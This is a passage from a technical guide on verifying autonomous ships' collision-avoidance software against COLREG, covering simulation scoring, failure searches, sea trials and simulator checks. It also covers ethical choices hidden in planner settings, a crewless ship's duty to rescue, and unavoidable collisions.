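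The boundaries between some of these rules are unclear. COLREG defines overtaking as approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, but it gives no angle for a head-on meeting. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, report that court decisions point to courses within 6 degrees of opposite. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use 5 degrees. If two ships meet on courses 5.5 degrees from opposite, one ship's software might treat the meeting as a crossing and hold course. That ship may pass a test that uses the 5-degree limit but fail one that uses the 6-degree limit, because both ships must turn in a head-on meeting.

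When poor visibility prevents vessels from seeing each other, rule 19 applies and neither is the stand-on vessel. The example ship may sail in visibility of one mile, so its software may have to switch between sets of duties during an encounter, when a vessel it has been tracking by radar comes into view. COLREG does not specify whether a vessel that appears only on a camera counts as being in sight. The company should agree an answer with the Administration before testing, because the answer determines which rules the testers apply.

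### Calculating the closest approach

Navigators judge the risk of collision by how close two vessels will come if both keep their course and speed, and how soon they will reach that point. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 studies of ship navigation algorithms and found that 82% defined safety by one of these two measures.

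Let r be the other vessel's position minus the ship's own, and v the other vessel's velocity minus the ship's own, each written as an east part and a north part. Then:

- Time to closest approach: t = −(r · v) / |v|²
- Distance at closest approach: d = |r + tv|

r · v is the product of the two east parts plus the product of the two north parts. If t is negative, the vessels are already moving apart.

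Suppose the example ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 3 miles east and 3 miles north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. Then r = (3, 3) and v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). This gives r · v = −72 and |v|² = 288, so t = 72/288 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. After 15 minutes the other ship's relative position is (3 − 3, 3 − 3), so d is zero and the ships collide.

The other ship is on the example ship's starboard side, so the example ship has to give way. If it immediately turns 60 degrees to starboard, its velocity becomes (10.4, 6) and v becomes (−22.4, −6). The ships are then closest after about 9.5 minutes, when they are 2.1 miles apart. The other ship passes ahead and to port (left), and the example ship later crosses behind it.

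A 60-degree turn to port would produce exactly the same closest distance. But the example ship would then cross ahead of the other ship, which it should avoid under rule 15, and the two ships would take 35 minutes to reach their closest point. A test that measured only distance would pass both manoeuvres.

### Ample time, safe distance and good seamanship

The example also shows that "ample time" is hard to measure, because it depends partly on how long people on other ships are willing to wait. If the ship waits five minutes before making the same turn to starboard, the closest distance falls from 2.1 miles to 1.4, and if it waits ten minutes, to 0.7. The ship could wait just under eight minutes and still meet a company's one-mile minimum, but by then the ships would be only two miles apart, and the officer on the other ship may have decided that the example ship is not going to give way.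 Rule 17 allows that officer to act too, and the two manoeuvres may conflict.

A "safe distance" depends on where the ships are. One mile is reasonable in open water but impossible in the 200-metre-wide channel. The company could set a separate minimum for each part of the route, but it would also have to allow for the other vessel's size, speed and freedom to move.

"Good seamanship" is the hardest of the three to test because it covers practices that nobody has listed in full. A good navigator might slow down so that the ship's wash doesn't swamp a kayak, or avoid a turn that would leave a ferry without room to maneuver. Testers can include such cases, but passing them would not show that the software can handle cases they left out.

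*The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe et al., 2025) explains that the rules are deliberately vague so that they fit a wide range of situations. IMO has not replaced the vague wording with figures. The MASS Code calls for "timely" decisions and adds that avoiding one accident should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. The second provision means that testers cannot judge a manoeuvre only by its effect on one other ship.

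### When a ship should break the rules

Rule 2 allows for special circumstances in which a ship has to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. In the crossing above, a group of kayaks close to starboard could make the usual turn more dangerous than slowing down or turning to port. An automatic checker that only tests for compliance with rule 15 might fail the ship for taking the safer action.

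A simple compliance rate therefore measures the wrong thing. Suppose that experienced mariners review 1,000 simulated encounters, decide in which of them a ship ought to depart from the ordinary rules, and then compare their answers with what the software did:

| | Departure unnecessary | Departure necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The ship followed the ordinary rules | 960 | 8 |
| The ship departed from them | 12 | 20 |

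The ship followed the ordinary rules in 96.8% of encounters and acted correctly in 98%. But it acted correctly in only 20 of the 28 dangerous encounters (71%), where it needed to depart from those rules. If the supplier changed the software so that the ship always followed the ordinary rules, its compliance rate would rise to 100%, but it would mishandle all 28 dangerous encounters.

The mariners should give their answers before they see what the software did, because a successful manoeuvre can easily look necessary afterwards. They should also check how the danger arose. A ship that does not respond to a crossing vessel for 13 minutes may then have no safe way to follow the rules. The test should count the delay as a failure even if the emergency manoeuvre was the best one left.

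### Fixed scenarios

The simplest test is to place the ship and one or more other vessels at set starting positions in a simulator, run the encounter, and check whether they keep apart and follow the rules. Researchers often reuse the same encounters to compare systems. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, tested a learned controller on a set of encounters with a single ship and on the 18 multi-ship Imazu problems, which date back to 1987. The controller avoided every collision. Eriksen and colleagues' system also avoided every collision in three test scenarios, some with vessels that ignored COLREG.

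These results are old, and tests of this size were normal at the time. Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 studies published between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 86 relied on simulations of 1 to 12 scenarios, 3 used a real or model boat, and the other 43 reported no verification or validation.

Passing all 18 Imazu problems is limited evidence that a system is reliable. Even if the problems were a random sample of encounters, a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than about 15% of encounters. They aren't a random sample, and because they are public, a supplier can adjust its software until it passes them. An operator can make this harder by slightly changing every starting course and speed. A hundred variations of each problem would give 1,800 runs, and a system that passes the original but fails nearby versions has probably been tuned to the test.

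Fixed scenarios are more useful for checking updates. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the effects of changing complex software are hard to predict, and that EU rules on marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after a change. If a company reruns the same encounters after every update, it can at least see which manoeuvres have changed.

### Turning rules into scores

To judge thousands of simulations automatically, engineers need to write COLREG in a form that a computer can check. They can use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when, with operators such as "always", "eventually" (at some point within a stated period) and "until". Krasowski and Althoff write the crossing rule roughly like this: if a crossing encounter is going to last at least 60 seconds, the ship must make a clear turn (at least 20 degrees) within 130 seconds, and at some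 point between 60 and 200 seconds it must no longer be on a collision course.

Signal temporal logic, a variant of this notation, also scores how far a ship is from breaking or meeting a requirement. If the requirement is that two ships always stay at least one mile apart, the score is the smallest distance between them minus one mile. The ship passes if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. If the requirement only has to be met "eventually", the score comes from the best moment in the period instead of the worst. If the ship has to meet several requirements at once, its overall score is the lowest of the separate scores.

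Suppose the example ship must stay at least one mile away and turn at least 30 degrees to starboard within two minutes. The two requirements have different units, so the engineers divide the distance margin by one mile and the turning margin by 30 degrees. If the ship turns immediately, the crossing gives these scores:

| Turn | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Distance score | Turn score | Overall score |
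|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to starboard | 0.37 | −0.63 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 20° to starboard | 0.74 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 30° to starboard | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° to starboard | 2.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° to port | 2.12 | 1.12 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

The scores in the table show by how much each manoeuvre passes or fails. A 30-degree turn passes with no margin, so a small error could make it fail. The 20-degree turn fails here, although it would count as a clear turn under Krasowski and Althoff's definition. Somebody has to choose these limits and the scale of the scores. If the company divided the turning margin by 10 degrees instead of 30, the overall score for the 60-degree turn to starboard would rise from 1.00 to 1.12 with no change in the manoeuvre.

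A score can also be high because a rule was never activated. The crossing rule has the form "if there is a crossing, then turn", so a ship satisfies it whenever the checker fails to recognise a crossing. If 9,000 of 10,000 simulations contain no crossing, a 99% pass rate for the rule may mean that the ship failed 100 of the 1,000 crossings it met. The supplier should therefore report how many encounters activated each rule.

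### Searching for failures

There are too many possible encounters to simulate them all. With 36 bearings, 36 courses, 10 speeds and 5 starting distances, there are 64,800 encounters with one other ship. At one second per simulation, running them all takes 18 hours. With two other ships there are about 4.2 billion encounters, which would take 133 years.

Testers can use scores to search for failures. Krasowski and Althoff credit Tobias Torben and colleagues with writing COLREG in signal temporal logic to test autonomous vessels automatically. Torben's team combined the logic with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses earlier test results to estimate the scores of untested encounters and the uncertainty of each estimate.

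On the example ship, such a search might begin by varying only the speed of a crossing vessel. Suppose the overall score is 0.9 at 10 knots, 0.6 at 15 and 0.2 at 20. The Gaussian process might estimate a score of 0.75, give or take 0.1, at 12.5 knots, and −0.2, give or take 0.4, at 24 knots. The next simulation should use 24 knots, where a failure is more likely and the estimate is less certain. The program adds the result, recalculates its estimates and chooses the next speed. It can stop when it finds a failure, or when every estimated score is comfortably above zero.

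This works well if similar encounters lead to similar scores, but navigation software often contains abrupt switches. The ship may treat courses 5.9 degrees from opposite as a head-on meeting and courses 6.1 degrees from opposite as a crossing, and respond completely differently. If a fault affects only a narrow range between two tested angles, the estimates for that range can show the ship as safe with little uncertainty. Engineers can reduce this risk by running extra simulations on both sides of every threshold in the software, provided the supplier discloses the thresholds.

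Porres and colleagues describe a search method that uses a neural network to pick encounters that are likely to be difficult. A simulator runs these encounters, and the results train the network to pick better ones. In a test on a learned collision-avoidance system, the method generated 6,000 scenarios, most of them challenging.

Testing a high proportion of difficult encounters helps the company find faults but is of little use for estimating how often they will occur. If a search finds 60 failures in 6,000 runs, the ship will not necessarily fail in 1% of encounters at sea, because the search favours encounters likely to cause failures. Each failure might depend on a combination of speeds and courses that the ship will meet once a week or once a century. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have borrowed from aviation and the car industry, is designed to find the more likely failures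 first. Vasanthan and colleagues cite a 2024 application to ships.

*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) applies these searches to the points along a vessel's route, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) applies them to learned controllers. "Falsification" means looking for cases that break a stated requirement. If a supplier uses such cases to train its software, the company needs a different search for the acceptance test. Otherwise the test will mostly repeat failures that the supplier has already fixed.

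### Proving that software obeys

Another approach is to prevent the software from choosing a forbidden manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff did this for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Before each choice, a separate program determines which rule applies. If the ship has to give way, the program builds possible manoeuvres from 40-second segments. It keeps those that turn in the required direction, keep the ships' predicted positions from overlapping, and end with the ships no longer on a collision course. The controller can choose only from these.

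A second calculation covers other vessels that break the rules. It computes every position such a vessel could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If the autonomous ship might collide with that vessel by holding its course, an emergency controller takes over.

The researchers generated 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships and kept 600 of them for testing. They trained each type of controller ten times and averaged the results:

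| Controller | Runs with a collision | Rule violations per run | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with a penalty for collisions | 3.13% | 2.65 | 86.8% |
| Learned with added rewards for following COLREG | 2.85% | 2.24 | 90.7% |
| Restricted to verified manoeuvres | 0% | 0 | 86.3% |

In these tests, restricting a controller's choices eliminated collisions, while rewarding it for good behaviour hardly reduced them. Controllers restricted only after training still had no collisions or violations, but they reached their goals much less often, in fewer than half of the runs, probably because the restrictions led them into situations they had rarely or never met in training. A supplier that adds a safety filter to finished software should therefore test the whole system again.

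The proof assumes that there are only two vessels, both under power on the open sea, and that the ship knows the other's position, course and speed perfectly. The emergency calculation also assumes that the other ship travels at no more than 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. A 25-knot ferry would exceed that limit. An engineer could raise it, but the ship would then make more emergency manoeuvres.

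Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their emergency controller minimises the risk of collision, because COLREG does not define what would do so. They also give the emergency rule priority over the ordinary rules, which do not apply while it is active. This is a sensible way to treat rule 2, but it means that zero violations does not show that the ship obeyed the ordinary crossing and overtaking rules throughout. The emergency controller was active for about 6% of the time in the encounters they generated. A company should ask for both the number of violations and the share of time under emergency control.

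The proof also doesn't cover encounters between more than two ships. In these, COLREG may require the autonomous ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, and the rules don't explain how to resolve the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can verify compliance in such cases until regulators clarify the rules.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan et al., March 2026) presents a planner developed at Texas A&M University with four co-authors from the classification society ABS. The planner rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision, with a margin for errors in the other vessels' measured positions and speeds. It also requires the ship to pass on the side that COLREG prescribes, and treats shallow water as an obstacle.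 From the remaining velocities, it picks the one closest to the ship's intended course and speed.

Patil and colleagues report safe and compliant manoeuvres in simulations based on the Imazu problems. Their planner steers a ship rather than tests one, so a company would still have to test it. Its guarantee holds only while other vessels keep their course and speed and measurement errors stay within the assumed limits. If no permitted velocity remains, the planner stops the ship, which can be hazardous in the example ship's channel. The team plans to test the planner in a more advanced simulator that the university and ABS are developing.

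Other researchers check compliance with the rules while the ship is sailing. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a vessel will satisfy a navigation rule written in signal temporal logic. It scores compliance as a range instead of a single figure, to allow for errors in its model of the vessel. So far the researchers have used it in simulation. On the example ship, such a monitor could warn the remote operator of a possible violation when the lower end of the range fell below zero, while there was still time to act.

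### Trials at sea

IMO recommends that model tests or simulations precede the full-scale test but not replace it. The company submits the test procedure to the Administration beforehand. Afterwards, it submits a report that links the results to the design documents and the verification plan. If the tests involve a remote operations centre, the centre's provisional certificate limits the tests to a stated area and period.

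Porres and colleagues describe three levels of testing. In the first, all the ships are simulated. In the second, a real or model ship sails in restricted waters and reacts to simulated traffic. In the third, all the ships are real and sail in the open sea. Few researchers had gone beyond the first level by 2020, though Krasowski and Althoff mention a 2019 system that its developers tested in real encounters with two other vessels.

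Waiting for dangerous encounters at sea would take too long. Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 critical encounters in a month of traffic records from three large areas off the US coast. The company has to stage them, for example by hiring a workboat to play the other vessel. To keep this safe, engineers can shift the workboat's position in the navigation software by half a mile. The software then calculates a collision course, but the workboat will actually pass half a mile behind the ship. This tests the decision and the ship's movement, but not the sensors, because the engineers have replaced their data.

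Even staged trials produce little statistical evidence. To support a 99% success rate, the ship would have to complete the 299 trials without a failure, which would take 38 days at eight encounters a day and cover only one mix of encounters. The crews also know they are in a test, and will probably be more alert than the officer of a passing cargo ship at four in the morning. Sea trials are more useful for checking whether the simulator is accurate. If it is, the company can put more weight on the thousands of encounters it has simulated.

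### Testing the simulator

To check the simulator, engineers record its predictions for each staged encounter before running the encounter with the real ship. Suppose they do this for 30 encounters. In light winds, the predicted and actual closest distances differ by an average of 0.02 miles, but in winds above 10 metres per second the real ship passes 0.15 miles closer than predicted. The company then has to correct the simulator or add 0.15 miles to the minimum distance it requires in strong wind. If it corrects the simulator, it needs new encounters to check the correction.

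Simulated ships often move inaccurately because researchers simplify their movement. Waltz and Okhrin use a detailed model of a 320-metre tanker but assume no wind, current or waves. In Krasowski and Althoff's tests, the ship always moves in the direction it points, while a real container ship drifts sideways in a crosswind.

A late turn has little effect when a ship acts early. In the crossing example, starting the turn 30 seconds late reduces the closest distance by about 130 metres out of nearly 4,000. If the ship turns only two minutes before it would collide, the same delay reduces the closest distance by a quarter, from 520 metres to about 390. The simulator is therefore least reliable in close encounters, which an automatic search tends to find.

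The simulated sensors need errors too. If the example ship's software misjudges the crossing vessel's course by 10 degrees, roughly the error in the Zhoushan ferry trial, a collision course looks like a miss of 0.37 miles (nearly 700 metres). Software that acts only when the predicted passing distance is below 500 metres would hold its course. A simulator that gives the software perfect information would never reveal this failure. Neither would one that adds a new random error every second, because the software can average those errors out, whereas a real course error may last several minutes.

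Other ships are the hardest part to simulate. Many simulations keep them on a nearly constant course. Suppose the example ship turns 60 degrees to starboard, as before, and the officer on the crossing ship turns 60 degrees to port at the same moment. The officer's turn breaks rule 17, but it puts the ships back on a collision course, and they would now collide in 11 minutes instead of 15. The test should therefore include other ships that turn the wrong way, act late or do nothing at all.

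The simulated traffic should also include ships that react sensibly, though these can make the software look better than it is. If the other ships always give way in time, an autonomous ship that does nothing will avoid every collision. Engineers can check whether the software's own actions prevented a collision by rerunning each encounter with the other ship holding its course. Records of ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to how other ships will react, because people may treat an autonomous ship differently, as participants did in the simulator study by Conceição and colleagues.

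Some suppliers will not let a customer see how their software works, but testers can still connect it to a simulator and observe what it does. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is about this kind of testing. Co-simulation means running several simulators together, for example one for the ship's movement and another for its sensors. The company should check each simulator and the timing between them, because good software can fail if the test equipment adds a delay, and bad software can pass if the equipment leaves out a delay that occurs on the ship.

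### What human testers add

Automatic testing needs a method of deciding whether each run has passed. For COLREG, this method will sometimes be wrong because it applies fixed thresholds to terms that the rules leave open. Vasanthan and colleagues, who work for DNV, argue that human testers should remain closely involved. In their account, testers set up and monitor the automatic process, examine its results, carry out spot checks and design further tests based on past accidents or weaknesses they have noticed. They gradually learn how the software behaves and where its limits are.

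This argument is plausible, but the DNV researchers present no experiment to support it. For example, they do not show how often testers find mistakes that an automatic checker missed. A tester who has watched hundreds of good manoeuvres may also come to expect the next one to be good.

The company can estimate how often the automatic checker wrongly passes an encounter by having experienced mariners review a random sample. If the checker passes 100,000 encounters and the mariners find no wrong verdicts in a sample of 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the passes are wrong, which could still be 1,000 encounters. The reviewers should spend part of their time on encounters with scores just above zero, where wrong verdicts are more likely. They should also review some of the failures, since the checker may have marked a justified departure from the rules as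 a mistake. To test whether the reviewers are paying attention, the company can secretly add 20 encounters with known errors and count how many they find.

Two mariners should judge each encounter independently. If they agree on 95 of 100, the company can reasonably use their verdicts to correct the automatic checker. If they agree on only 70, the limits are probably too vague for either mariner's verdicts to be useful, and the company should go through the other 30 with them before it runs more simulations. Some disagreements may come from different experience, since a ferry captain regularly passes other vessels at distances that would alarm a tanker captain.

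Testers also have to decide when to stop. Vasanthan and colleagues describe encounters ranging from those a ship will meet within months to those it might meet once in 100 years. Testing should cover the common ones before the ship enters service, and then continue until the remaining risk is acceptable. The simulator cannot determine when that is, and an automatic search that has found no new failures for a week may be testing the wrong encounters. The DNV researchers believe that testers take on some of the responsibility that used to belong to the navigator. The company should therefore name someone who does not work for the supplier to decide when testing is complete.

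## Identifying the ethical choices in the ship's design

COLREG requires a safe speed but gives no figure, so somebody has to decide how much time the ship should give up to make a collision less likely. That decision may become a setting in the route planner, the software that chooses the ship's course and speed, without anyone calling it an ethical choice.

### What a planner's weights imply

Suppose the example ship is approaching an area where small boats cross its route. At full speed, the probability of a collision is 20 in a million. Slowing down would reduce it to 5 in a million and cost 6 minutes. The planner works out a cost for each option by multiplying the probability of a collision by a weight, C, and adding the minutes of delay. It then picks the cheaper option, so it slows down only if:

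(20 − 5) / 1,000,000 × C > 6

This means that the planner must count a collision as worse than 400,000 minutes of delay (C > 400,000). If a minute of delay costs the company 10 euros, that is 4 million euros. All these figures are assumptions.

An engineer may set C at 300,000 by trying different values until the simulated ship keeps to its timetable, without ever thinking of C as money. But this setting puts the cost of a collision at 3 million euros, and at that cost the ship keeps its speed. If the same choice comes up on all 624 passages, the company saves 62 hours a year, worth about 37,000 euros, but has one extra collision about every 107 years. A fleet of 20 such ships would have one extra collision about every five years.

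Whether 3 million euros is too low depends partly on what the figure covers. Suppose the supplier uses expected repair bills, as in the earlier tanker example, and puts the bill for hitting a kayak at 5,000 euros. Slowing down for a kayak would then save 7.5 cents on average but cost 60 euros, so the ship would never slow down for one.

The company should ask who chose the figure, what it includes, and whether the people in the boats would accept it, since they bear most of the risk and gain little or nothing from the six minutes. A supplier could fairly reply that all transport trades time against risk, and that no ship could leave port without accepting some risk. Officers on crewed ships make the same trade when they keep up speed to catch a tide, but they decide case by case and share some of the danger. An autonomous ship's setting applies on every passage, and the person who chose it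 is safe ashore.

Using a fixed limit instead of the weight still involves an ethical judgement. If the collision probability may never exceed 10 in a million, the ship will slow down in the example however long the delay, but it will not slow down to reduce a probability of 9 in a million to 1 in a million, even if the delay would be only a second.

Small changes to such settings can have large effects. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, ran simulations in which different parameter values led collision-avoidance software to act differently. It warns that the effects of tuning an algorithm for a particular ship and voyage are basically unknown without thorough testing.

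### Making the list

Route planners are only one place to look. Lera St.Clair finds values in the origin of the data, in the assumptions behind a model and in the way an algorithm weighs options. On the example ship, the list might begin like this:

| Part of the design | What somebody has to choose | The judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | How many to collect of each kind of boat | Whose boats the cameras should recognise best |
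| Detection software | How confident it must be before it treats an object as real | How many needless delays are worth one extra boat detected |
| Passing distance | Whether small open boats get more room | How much the company owes to people who capsize easily |
| Fallback state | Where the ship waits | Who has to live with a disabled ship nearby |
| Task allocation | Who may order a diversion | Whether a delivery deadline can hold up a rescue |

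To extend the list, the company can go through the settings and ask who would be worse off if each one changed. Changing the engine's oil less often mainly affects the company. Requiring the software to be more confident before it reacts to a faint echo affects people in small boats. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, testers can estimate some of them in a simulator. For example, if the ship in the planner example accepts a delay of 4 minutes but not 5, its weight for a collision is between 2.7 and 3.3 million euros.

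Some ethical choices in the ship's design do not appear as settings. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes risk transfer among the ethical factors in design. Removing the crew transfers risk if it makes seafarers safer and people on other boats less safe. The paper also discusses trade-offs between capability and risk, such as whether to let the ship sail in thicker fog so that it misses fewer deliveries.

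A list written only by engineers will probably have gaps. *Autonomous Shipping Systems* (Wang, Cavalcante Siebert and van den Hoven, 2020) applies value-sensitive design to shipping, which means considering from the start the people a technology affects. For the example ship, these people would include anglers, ferry passengers, the lifeboat crew and the seafarers it replaces.

### Rescue by a ship with no crew

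Under article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, flag states must require masters to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea. Masters who learn that people in distress need help must also go to them as fast as possible, where this can reasonably be expected. Neither duty requires them to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger. Chapter V of SOLAS also requires ships to assist. Halog notes in *(No) Help in Sight* that a 1910 convention already extended the duty to enemies. According to *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022), states and leading scholars regard the duty as customary international law.

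Some legal writers think that an uncrewed ship has a weaker duty to rescue people at sea, because nobody can reasonably expect a ship without a crew to pull them out of the water or look after them. Halog replies that the duty would be useless if a ship could escape it by having no means of rescue. In his view, an obligation to rescue implies an obligation to prepare. An uncrewed ship cannot provide trained medical care, but it could carry equipment for climbing aboard and a space with food, water and medical supplies. He concludes that the real obstacle is cost, and that commercial considerations alone cannot outweigh the duty to save lives.

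One answer to Halog is that every ship's ability to rescue people depends on how its owner chose to build it, and the law has never required all ships to be equally capable. His argument shows that an uncrewed ship must have some ability to rescue people, but not how much. *Naval robots and rescue* (2017), which is about uncrewed warships, argues only that they should be able to make "some contribution" to search and rescue.

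In 2024, an IMO working group called for further discussion of whether autonomous ships should have to give only limited assistance to people in distress. The International Maritime Rescue Federation objected that rescue at sea depends on the nearest ship, particularly in remote waters with few lifeboats or aircraft. In June 2025, IMO decided that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress, as Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports. Chapter 21 of the MASS Code now calls for a rescue plan specific to the ship, equipment that works safely without a crew, and safe accommodation for survivors until they reach a place of safety. Survivors should also be able to talk to the remote operations centre.

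The company still has a lot to decide. Suppose a yacht sinks five miles from the example ship, which can be there in 25 minutes. A radio call would reach the remote operations centre, but people without a radio can only wave or shout. The company must decide whether the ship should look and listen for them, and what it should do if it finds them while the link is down. It also needs a way to get them aboard that keeps them clear of the propeller and doesn't rely on a ladder up a three-metre hull, because their hands may be too cold to grip it.

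Yachts often sink in bad weather, when the waves may be above the autonomous ship's 2.5-metre limit. The master of a crewed ship could refuse a rescue that would seriously endanger the crew. With nobody on board, that exception covers only danger to the ship, which is a much weaker reason to leave people in the water. But a ship that loses control beside a life raft could kill the people in it. The company should decide before the ship enters service how far beyond its operating limits the master may take it.

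The planner must not treat a rescue as an ordinary delay. A 50-minute diversion costs 500 euros at the assumed rate, and software that adds this to its other costs may keep the ship on its original course. The master should be able to order the diversion without asking the people who deal with customers. The rescue plan should also specify where the ship would take survivors, since the treaties give no clear rule on this.

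The cost argument depends heavily on the route. Suppose the equipment and shelter cost 300,000 euros over 25 years, or 12,000 a year. If the ship is the nearest help once in 10 years and saves one life in every two such rescues, each life saved costs 240,000 euros, far less than even the 3 million euros the planner assigned to a collision. On a coast with so many lifeboats that the ship is needed only once in 200 years, the figure rises to 4.8 million euros. A company there could argue for simpler equipment, but it could not justify having none, because the ship may still be the nearest help to someone in the water.

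### Small boats that the sensors often miss

Kayaks and wooden fishing boats are harder to detect than cargo ships, so the same software protects their crews less well. L. He (2024), in *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues*, adds that many small coastal boats communicate poorly, do not follow COLREG and change course or stop without warning. Avoidance software is therefore more likely to mispredict their movements, even when it detects them.

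The detection threshold can make this worse. Suppose the ship picks up a faint echo that may be a boat. If it is a boat and the ship does not slow down, the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000. Slowing down removes that risk and costs 60 euros. If the planner's figure for a collision is 4 million euros, the ship should slow down whenever the chance that the echo is a boat exceeds 1.5%, since 0.015 × 0.001 × 4,000,000 = 60. A supplier who sets the threshold for slowing down at 60% is in effect using a figure of 100,000 euros. That is one-fortieth of the planner's figure, and it would apply to people in boats with weak echoes.

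A low threshold causes more false alarms. That is a good reason to improve the sensors or to slow down where small boats are common, but not to leave the threshold at 60% without telling anyone what that implies.

The IMO's MASS Code contains one sentence on bias: developers should design software "to prevent unintended bias". A kayak returns a weak radar echo because of physics, and nobody intended that. But once tests have shown that the ship detects kayaks less reliably than larger vessels, and the company has accepted this, it can hardly call the bias unintended.

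Even if the ship detected every type of vessel equally well, kayakers would face a greater risk, because a collision that dents a cargo ship can kill a kayaker. The company has to choose between aiming for equal detection, equal risk of death, or extra protection for the people most likely to die. It also has to choose who pays for the added safety. If 500 local kayakers each bought a 300-euro transponder, they would spend 150,000 euros. If the ship slowed down for 6 minutes on 200 summer passages, the company would lose 12,000 euros a year. Transponders have the advantage of making the kayaks visible to crewed ships too. But the kayakers were there first, and the ship would still have to avoid anyone whose transponder battery was flat.

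### When every manoeuvre endangers someone

L. He describes two cases in which a ship may have no harmless option. In the first, it will hit one of two vessels whatever it does. In the second, it meets a small boat that is breaking the rules in a narrow channel, and must either hold its course or steer out of the way.

The study put such situations to 31 masters, mates, pilots, maritime lawyers and officials, at least four of whom did not reply. A supertanker master would ram the vessel in the way, because a loaded tanker manoeuvres badly and might spill its oil if it ran aground. Two masters of bulk and container ships would also refuse to run aground, but would slow down as much as possible. Almost all the second and third mates preferred running aground to hitting the vessel. The pilots would slow down, anchor if necessary and call for tugs. One master said the question tested human nature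 rather than ship handling.

The survey was small and informal, so it can't show what most mariners would do. But the disagreement among the mariners surveyed still undermines the idea that software can simply copy a good mariner. One of the lawyers also warned that the owner could lose protection from liability if a collision looked intentional or reckless. A written rule that selects which boat to hit might create that risk by making the collision look intentional.

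The second case is easier for the example ship than for a crewed one. Running aground would injure nobody on board, so the choice is mainly between endangering the people in the boat and damaging the hull, with a possible fuel spill. Most people would probably want the ship to run aground. However, the software may treat shallow water as an obstacle it must never enter, and so rule out the best option before comparing it with the others.

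*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) sets out two rules for cars. Under the first, which the paper attributes to Kant, the car keeps to its intended course even if a collision is unavoidable. Under the second, the car steers towards the collision with the least severe injuries.

Suppose the example ship will hit an open boat if it holds its course, with two expected deaths, or a yacht if it turns, with 0.5 expected deaths. Under the first rule it holds its course, and under the second it turns. The second rule saves more lives on average, but the people on the yacht were in no danger until the ship turned towards them. It also depends on numbers that the ship can't measure well. If the cameras show one person on the yacht's deck and four more are asleep below, turning could kill more people than holding course. The first rule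 needs no such estimates, but it makes who dies depend on the route planned that morning, which is arbitrary.

Legislators have made limited progress. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving gives human life priority over other interests and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Participants at the *MASS 2020 Workshop* (2020) proposed a similar ban for autonomous ships. Neither settles whether a ship may turn towards one person to avoid hitting two. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the German act's approach to dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

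Some people think these cases distract from more important ones. Lera St.Clair calls the trolley problem, in which someone can steer a runaway tram towards one person to save several, "insufficient to guide us". She argues that it can hide other ethical questions, such as whether the people who could have prevented an accident did their best. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* finds that experiments on the subject often lack real-world validity.

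*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives an invented example that fits this view. A remote operator sees that an uncrewed ship is heading for a collision, but the link fails, and the ship's own avoidance system takes over and sends the wrong inputs to other systems. The crew of the other vessel expect the ship to follow COLREG, and several of them die, although the software never chooses between victims. The choices that mattered came earlier, when people decided how much to test the system and how far to rely on the link.

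In contrast, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) argues that even perfectly functioning automated vehicles will crash, and that some of these crashes will require complex ethical decisions. If nobody chooses a rule for these cases, the ship's behaviour will follow from settings chosen for other reasons. Dilemmas are also extreme versions of a common problem, because a ship that passes between two boats divides the risk between them even when it hits neither.

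Both sides have a point, so the company should divide its effort according to the risk. If one passage in a million ends in a true dilemma, the planner's decision to slow down in the earlier example prevents 15 collisions for every dilemma. The company should therefore give most of its attention to the weights, but also write a short rule for dilemmas. The rule could begin with slowing down, which usually makes a collision less severe whichever boat the ship hits.

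### Pollution, property and the timetable

Under the MASS Code, a ship's fallback response should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, but the Code does not rank these four. Putting life first is easy to defend. Ranking the environment against property is harder, partly because the company pays for damage to its own hull but may not pay for all the damage to a beach.

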